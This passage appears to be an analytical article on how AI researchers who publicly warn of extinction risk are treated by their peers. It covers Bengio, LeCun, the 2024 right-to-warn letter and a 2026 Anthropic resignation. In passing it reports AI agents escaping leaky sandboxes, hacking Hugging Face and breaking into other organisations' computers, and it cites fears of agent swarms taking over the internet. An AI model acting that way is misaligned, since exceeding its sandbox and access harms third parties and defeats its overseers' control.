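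Colleagues could fairly find this explanation irritating, since it suggests that some of them disagree because they can't face the truth. Bengio softens it by saying that he probably has biases too, and he criticises both people who are certain of doom and people who ridicule the fear as science fiction. He was blunter in an Obsolete interview, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. When the interviewer mentioned critics who call the risk speculative, he said he thought this was "dishonest", because nobody can collect statistics on human extinction before it happens. Bengio was questioning his critics' character, as the dissenter had in the quarrel between Russell and LeCun.

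Most of the disagreement he describes is about substance. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he answers the objections he had been hearing. One was that it is pointless to write safety rules for machines nobody understands yet, just as nobody could have written rules for airliners before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replied that he used to think the same, but that a technology with over 100 million users was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He also broke the question into four probabilities, all of which assume that governments don't change the rules:

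- *A*: within ten years, we will know how to build superhuman AI cheaply enough for a midsize company.
- *B*: given *A*, someone will tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly:

*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*)

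The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of *B* and *C* happens, if they are independent. Suppose a worried researcher puts *A* at 50%, *B* and *C* at 30% each, and *D* at 80%. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.2, or about 5%. A sceptic who accepts the same *B* and *C* but puts *A* at 5% and *D* at 95% gets about 0.13%, which is 40 times smaller. The two can consider each other honest and clever and still disagree about whether the subject deserves any attention.

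In October 2023 LeCun posted on Facebook asking experts who didn't believe in the threat of extinction to speak up, and Bengio argued with him there, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*. In the Portuguese experiments, students were hardest on a respected dissenter when an equally respected member defended the popular view. Bengio had such an opponent in LeCun, but he reports uneasy colleagues, strong disagreement and polarised arguments on social media. He doesn't mention losing collaborators or having his honesty attacked, though he may have been too tactful to say so.

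Bengio later took more prominent roles. In November 2023 he became head of an international report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, loosely modelled on those of the UN's climate panel. He now also leads LawZero, a non-profit working on safer kinds of AI, and in January 2026 he said its research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", according to Goldman (2026). By November he was again stressing the danger, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Like Hinton's briefing for senators, his appointment to the report reflects the confidence of governments more than that of other machine learning researchers.

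### LeCun's position in October 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, slightly rearranges what he told Fortune. He said he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction, and that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents acted out of control. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

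LeCun considers these incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents did what people had asked them to do and were supposed to be in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI laboratories don't understand the basics of cybersecurity. Forlini points out that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint about the sandboxes that week, but as a reason to think that AI might do great harm. LeCun is right that the problem is ordinary engineering if the laboratories can fix their security, but if they can't, a more capable agent will do more damage when it gets out.

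More broadly, LeCun thinks language models are useful products but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions (Unsupervised Learning, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, 2026). His company is working on an alternative, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but he held similar views before he founded it.

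At an event in Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing AI development. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. He also said that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that building AI with proper standards is safer than building jet aircraft. He added that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take control, because AI improves gradually across many fields. The software exception is a problem for his first argument, because an agent needs software skills to break into other people's computers.

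He also thinks the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he said talk of extinction was already making some high school students depressed. He told Fortune that when Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, say AI could kill everyone, they frighten the public and run the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy". He had been harsher earlier on the social network Threads, The Decoder reported. He noted there that Amodei warned of doom yet kept working on human-level AI, and concluded that Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a huge superiority complex. Amodei is a researcher by background, so this is plainly derogation of an insider.

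LeCun's harshness toward Amodei doesn't show a black sheep effect, because he insults outsiders too. In the Fortune interview he called effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has put great effort into the risks of AI, "super toxic" and "a complete disaster". Many of its followers have never trained a model. He said that those inside AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia". His harshness seems to depend on something other than membership. His remark on Threads suggests that he objects to Amodei selling a technology that Amodei says could be catastrophic. Hinton left Google and Bengio has turned to safety research, so neither is open to the same accusation.

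Friendship would explain the difference equally well. LeCun has known Hinton and Bengio for decades and shares his most important prizes with them, while Amodei runs a company whose approach he rejects. He treats them all alike on the effects of AI on jobs, a subject in which none of them is an expert. Capacity reports that he told people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me" about it.

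### Why famous dissenters are a poor guide

The treatment of Russell, Hinton and Bengio therefore mostly doesn't fit the black sheep effect. Their critics mostly attacked their claims, sometimes scornfully, rather than the men themselves. Jordan's remark about Hinton is the clearest exception. None of the three visibly lost standing. In the one close comparison with an outsider, Etzioni treated the insider more favourably than he treated Bostrom. But there is little evidence about the treatment of outsiders. Ng accused companies, not particular people, and LeCun's remarks about effective altruism cover both insiders and outsiders.

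The critics are also a small and unusual group. Most machine learning researchers have never said publicly what they think of Hinton, and they may judge him more kindly or more harshly than LeCun, who gives many interviews. Journalists also prefer to report conflict. Business Insider called an October 2023 argument a "huge fight" in the same week that the participants were posting pictures of each other as friends.

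Rank is a bigger problem, because all three had built up enormous idiosyncrasy credit before they warned anyone and were hard to punish. Russell and Bengio were established professors, and Hinton had retired from the only employer that could have dismissed him. Jordan's interview hints at how much rank might matter, because he discussed both senior and junior people. He said that Bengio was "a little different" because he does practical work on safety, and he associated Hinton with science fiction. He was harshest on the young people who resign from AI companies with a warning. He called them naive, described their resignations as a moralising performance, and said that they already had their stock options. He also said that many of them weren't really engineers, which comes close to saying that they were never members of the group.

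Idiosyncrasy credit predicts that ordering, but Jordan gave a different reason for each judgment, and he may simply believe those reasons. One interview isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Famous cases could be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 researchers warn of catastrophe, ten of them famous, and that warning seriously damages the careers of 5% of the famous researchers and 40% of the others. Someone who studied only the famous ten would have a 60% chance of finding no damaged careers, even though nearly 400 of the others had suffered. If the researchers with the most to lose expect this and stay silent, even a complete study of everyone who spoke would understate the danger of speaking out.

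People who stay silent leave little trace, but Bengio has described a student who spoke up. He supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was already very concerned about catastrophic risk roughly a decade before Bengio was. Bengio told Obsolete that he "didn't really pay too much attention". Krueger went on to a doctorate with one of Bengio's colleagues, so the worry evidently didn't end his career. He wasn't punished, but he didn't get much of a hearing either, even though he was an insider with daily access to one of the most influential people in the field.

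## How were AI company researchers received when they resigned and warned?

Researchers at AI companies have much less protection than Hinton or Bengio. Few are famous, and their employers control their salary, shares and often what they may say in public. Some have resigned and warned anyway. The public arguments over the two best-known episodes, in 2024 and 2026, show how at least some colleagues reacted.

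### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He had studied philosophy and worked on forecasting and policy, so an engineer at OpenAI might have seen him as one of the safety people rather than a fellow machine learning researcher.

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. In May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and that the agreement forbade any mention of its existence. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

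Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision, some of them signed by executives, including Altman. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo, who had accepted the loss of his shares, kept them.

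None of this tells us much about his colleagues. OpenAI wrote the agreement before he criticised anyone and applied it to people who left for any reason, so the company was protecting its image rather than singling out a deviant.

### Thirteen signatures, six of them anonymous

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and to regulators, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

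| Signatories | By name | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

Nobody who still worked at OpenAI signed by name. The obvious explanation is that they feared for their jobs, though signing anonymously also hid their identities from teammates. The two former employees who signed anonymously had no job at OpenAI to lose, but they may have worried about their shares or about what people in a small industry would think of them.

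OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at the company, sympathised with some of the letter's aims but objected to letting staff disclose confidential information when they judged it necessary. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if they expected those researchers to denounce the product later.

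Achiam predicted that safety researchers who had never signed anything would lose standing. His objection also fits the experiments on criticism in front of outsiders, in which people objected more to the audience than to the criticism itself. He disagreed with the signatories but didn't derogate them, since he didn't accuse them of lying or seeking attention. But he was one person, and colleagues who thought worse of the signatories had little reason to say so.

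Leaving OpenAI doesn't seem to have ruined anyone's career. Jan Leike, who had led much of its safety research, resigned that May and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. Kokotajlo founded a non-profit and in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress that became one of the most discussed documents in the field. Neel Nanda, the one current employee who signed by name, kept leading a research team at Google DeepMind.

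These researchers are a small group with rare skills, and AI companies were competing fiercely for staff at the time. Leike also joined a direct rival, and in the chat-room experiments people were harshest on members who left to do that. His former teammates may have resented him for it but been unable to harm him.

### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone teaches it how to behave. It is the central work of both companies, so Coxon was closer than Kokotajlo to an ordinary member of the group he criticised.

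The researcher who resigned from Anthropic wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they had to get there first because no rival would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

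Coxon's most quoted claim was that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. He added that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces the post. Outsiders can read the same research on AI risk as Coxon, but they can't hear these private conversations, so his membership in the group should have counted most when he reported them. His colleagues could also confirm or deny what he reported.

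He had much less misconduct to reveal. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The headline called him a whistleblower, a label that made people judge dissenters more kindly in the experiments by Rios and Ingraffia. But he was an internal critic who made a prediction and exposed no particular wrongdoing.

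### What his colleagues agreed with

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. That period runs to 2036, whereas Coxon was talking about the end of this decade, so they agreed less closely than many reports implied. NDTV quotes Hubinger as adding that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves.

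Others followed within a day. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. In one of the posts that Zeteo collected, Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wasn't sure about literal extinction, but he called the pace of progress terrifying.

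*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a pseudonymous technology blog, reports further support. Joe Benton of Anthropic joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and two OpenAI safety employees said the laboratories should slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was a time for extreme caution.

Coxon had made several claims at once, however, and his colleagues didn't endorse them equally:

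| Coxon's claim | How people at the companies responded |
|---|---|
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Hubinger, Marks, Wang and Turner agreed |
| Senior people are more afraid than they sound in the press | Marks said that senior staff worry most |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger said that Anthropic is trying its best |
| Preventing a race may require a temporary ban on improving models | Amodei wanted a slower pace but no halt to training |

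The row on responsibility tests how the group treats an internal critic, because only there did Coxon say that his colleagues were doing something wrong. Hubinger politely declined to agree. Marks came closer to agreeing, explaining that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. That is nearly Coxon's account of Anthropic, but Marks presented it more as a predicament than as a fault.

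Saying that AI might kill everyone was hardly deviant at Anthropic by September 2026. Coxon's colleagues could agree with this part of his post without conceding anything about their own conduct. They did concede that they had no adequate solution. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning superintelligence, wrote that the company has no plan yet for doing so and isn't clearly on track to get one.

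Most of the colleagues who agreed at length also worked on safety. Turner's job was to think about how to stop AI from killing people, so he was unlikely to call the danger imaginary. The reactions of other pretraining researchers would be the most informative, because they were still doing the job Coxon had quit. Research on moral rebels predicts that they would be the most irritated by him, but few of them seem to have commented publicly.

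### What the companies said

Huamani (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that neither company had immediately answered the Associated Press. According to paddo, Anthropic later gave CBS a statement about the strength of its safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news organisations.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then partly sided with Coxon. On 12 September he published an essay calling for slower AI development. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) headlined an interview with his remark that the industry had "lied" for too long about the risks. The remark supports Coxon's claim about public and private statements, although Amodei may have meant other companies.

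The essay explains where Amodei and Coxon disagree. Amodei was worried about AI that builds the next generation of AI, and about the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. But he wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and paddo complains that he adopted Coxon's diagnosis while keeping Anthropic in charge of its own speed, which would mean he gave up nothing by agreeing.

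That seems a little harsh, because a chief executive who publicly calls for his industry to slow down gives regulators and rivals something to quote against him. But Amodei did give Coxon credit without granting what he asked for. The intergroup sensitivity experiments mostly didn't measure whether the group changed its behavior, which is presumably what a researcher who resigns wants.

Two respected researchers from outside the companies also supported Coxon. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, which cites CNBC, Bengio said on 9 September that scientists at the leading laboratories often notice risks months before a model's public release, so society needs to hear them and take them seriously. His argument is based on their access to information, so it would apply equally to an auditor with the same access. It supports Coxon's warning only moderately, because Coxon's fears were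 mostly about models that nobody had built yet.

Paul Christiano said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) notes that Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. Christiano had worried about the problem for years, so his support shows that Coxon had eminent allies, but not that Coxon had persuaded anyone.

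### Who objected, and why

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could reach such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. According to another account, he joined in July, which would make it about two months. Any of these periods is short, which weakens his claims about Anthropic's culture in particular. But Bremmer ignored Coxon's time at OpenAI, and colleagues with much longer service confirmed the main claim.

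The security researcher Nathan Hamiel attacked Coxon's judgement in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), calling the claim preposterous and writing that Coxon was "huffing the fumes" from that factory. This is derogation, but of the whole culture of the AI laboratories. Hamiel thinks Coxon is wrong because he is too typical of the group, which makes him nearly the opposite of a black sheep.

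Other critics wanted a clearer argument. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard way of breaking down a risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The exposure is what could be lost, in this case every human life. The hazard is the thing that might do the damage, and the vulnerability is how badly it would damage what is exposed. For a flood, the exposure is the value of the houses by the river, the hazard is the chance of high water, and the vulnerability is the share of that value the water would destroy. Benthall complains that people who warn about AI describe a gigantic exposure but name the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague to assess.

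Coxon had been a bit more specific than that, writing of superhuman systems that could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. But he didn't explain how they would get from there to killing everyone, or why defences would fail, which would have been hard to do in seven posts. Field's respondents made the same complaint about the warnings they read, so many machine learning researchers would probably side with Benthall on this.

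Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, by the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), objects to how people repeated this warning and argues that reporting it as a date turns it into a different claim. A prediction of extinction by 2030 needs separate arguments that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that nobody will survive. A reporter at Fortune (2026) was frustrated that posts like Coxon's leave the public unsettled and unsure what to do, although Coxon did mention a temporary ban.

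These critics included a political scientist, a security researcher, a physicist and a journalist, so their reactions show how outsiders received Coxon rather than how his own group did. The best-known sceptics among machine learning researchers were LeCun and Jordan, whose October interviews covered the wider alarm about AI and not only Coxon.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The most common accusation was that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Benthall found the timing suspicious because Anthropic and OpenAI were both about to sell shares to the public. According to Nolan, Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and reportedly hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

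In 2023 Ng made the related accusation that large companies seek regulatory capture, meaning laws that hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing this through "fear-mongering". If complying with a safety law cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. 404 Media notes that many of the AI industry's fiercest critics would agree with Sacks that the fear is self-serving, even if they dislike hearing it from him.

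Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Axios reached a similar view of the September warnings after months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, but conceded that nobody can check warnings this vague. Reporters' impressions are some evidence of sincerity, but what the speakers stood to gain or lose is better evidence, because people who want to sell shares also try to sound sincere.

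Coxon has a fairly strong defence against the charge that he warned for profit. Anthropic employees' first shares vest after six months, and he left after four. If he had wanted to profit from a higher valuation, he could have kept quiet until early November, by which time the company hoped to have listed. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. So Jordan's complaint that the young people who resign already have their stock options is wrong about Coxon's Anthropic shares.

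He still holds his OpenAI shares, so he could gain if frightening talk pushes up the value of every leading AI company. But he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested that governments might have to ban further improvements for a while, which makes it less likely that he was trying to raise the share price. A desire for attention is harder to rule out. His first post had 169 million views within five days, and someone who gives up other shares may still want to be famous.

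There are also signs of planning. According to paddo, an exclusive quoting Coxon appeared in The Wall Street Journal 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. This shows that he wanted an audience and knew how to get one. Someone who honestly believed humanity was in danger would want an audience too, so this hardly helps to tell the two explanations apart.

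Pointing to personal sacrifice is a weaker reply on behalf of the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He may well mean it, but he gave up nothing by saying so, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do it once the company went public. Kokotajlo and Coxon, by contrast, had to act before anyone knew how things would turn out.

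Even when a researcher gives up a lot by resigning, the resignation is evidence only that they believe the warning. Colleagues may find Coxon more persuasive because, like the convicted criminal, he argued against his own interest. They would be right to stop thinking that he was advertising, but they would have no more reason than before to think that superintelligence is close, because sincere people with good jobs are often mistaken.

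Coxon's account is also evidence against the marketing theory. If executives frightened people to raise the value of their shares, they should sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon said he saw the opposite, and Marks's remark about senior employees supports this. Both men could be wrong about what others privately think, but a company using fear as advertising would hardly want its own alignment lead to announce that it had no plan.

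On 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agreed with him by telephone that there was too much alarm. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the whole thing was a coordinated "psyop".

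Trump and Sacks disagree about the motive for seeking regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, whereas Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting regulation because it would profit from it. Legislators could write a rule that does either, but the same rule can't both ruin a company and enrich it. Investors' first reaction was closer to Trump's view. Shares slipped that Monday morning on the prospect of a slower build-out, but these were mostly shares in suppliers of chips and construction materials, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed yet.

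Neither man is a machine learning researcher, so their opinions aren't evidence of how the field treats its own members, though they could have affected it. Trump attacked the company leaders who wanted oversight along with everyone else who was worried, which put Amodei on the same side as Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. A common opponent may have made it easier for Anthropic's staff to keep thinking of Coxon as one of them. But Hubinger, Marks and Amodei had all spoken before Trump did, so he can't have caused their support.

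### Did Coxon persuade anyone?

Many observers considered the colleagues' agreement bigger news than the resignation. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the original post. The replies may not prove that researchers listen to one of their own, though they are easy to read that way.

None of the colleagues quoted above said that Coxon's warning had changed their minds, though, as some should have if his membership had made it persuasive. Hubinger wrote that "we" already believed it, Wang described a common feeling, and Christiano had been worried for a decade. They were confirming a report about themselves. Coxon's membership put him in a position to make that report, but the intergroup sensitivity effect is about accepting criticism, and the part they accepted wasn't criticism.

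A change in what people felt able to say explains more. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had also resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. It reached about a million people, but his colleagues did not speak up in comparable numbers. He had been at the company longer than Coxon and was at least as much a member. But his letter was more general, about a world in peril from several crises at once, so the two warnings aren't directly comparable.

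In between, models from both companies broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Staff across the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and by September it had more than 1,300 signatories, according to Nolan. Pachocki published his own warning two days before Coxon's, so an employee who agreed with Coxon could point to the chief scientist of a rival company, which makes it much safer to speak. In 2024, no current OpenAI employee had signed the right-to-warn letter by name. That comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because the 2024 signatories were making demands of their employers, while most of the replies to Coxon made no demands.

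The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which people hide an opinion because it seems risky to voice, until one person speaks and makes it slightly safer for the next, and soon everyone who held the opinion is admitting to it. The order of events fits this description, since Coxon had already resigned, Hubinger was senior, and several less senior employees spoke up later that day. But the timing of the replies may also reflect when people woke up.

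Wang and Marks both wrote as if they had long known what their colleagues thought, so this would not be pluralistic ignorance, at least inside Anthropic. They seem to have shared their views with each other but not with the public. If Coxon's colleagues thought he had done something wrong, it would have been breaking that public silence. Their decision to join him in public suggests that many didn't mind.

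The researchers who did mind may have said nothing. The leading companies employ thousands of people, and journalists quoted about ten. Suppose 5,000 researchers read Coxon's post, and 1,000 agreed with it while 4,000 disagreed. If one in 100 of those who agreed replied in public, and one in 2,000 of those who disagreed, there would be 10 supportive replies and two hostile ones. Readers would see five supporters for every critic, even though four in five of the researchers disagreed.

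Such a difference in willingness to speak is quite plausible. An Anthropic engineer who thought Coxon was talking nonsense would have had to contradict the alignment lead and, a few days later, the chief executive, in front of an enormous audience. Journalists were also looking for insiders who would confirm the story. However, the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that concern extends well beyond ten people, although someone could sign that statement and still think Coxon was unfair to his employer.

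An anonymous survey of the companies' staff could settle most of this if it covered whether they agreed with Coxon about the danger, whether they agreed that their employer was acting irresponsibly, and whether they would want to work with him again. His colleagues' public replies are mainly evidence about the first question.

No poll seems to have measured how much researchers or the public trust insiders' warnings. Pollsters usually ask how worried people are about AI, but the answers depend on everything people have heard about it as well as on how much they trust the person giving the warning. A better poll would describe the same warning to everyone but tell some people that it came from a researcher who had resigned from an AI company, others that it came from one who still worked there, and others that it came from one who had never worked at such a company.

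By December 2026 it was also too early to know how the resignation had affected Coxon's career. He gave interviews to CNN and WIRED in September, and there seem to be no reports of either company punishing the employees who agreed with him. Amodei had endorsed their view on television, so it would have been hard for him to discipline them for it. Coxon may struggle to find another job training large models, since most of the companies that do this work are in the race he condemned, and it is unclear whether he would accept one.
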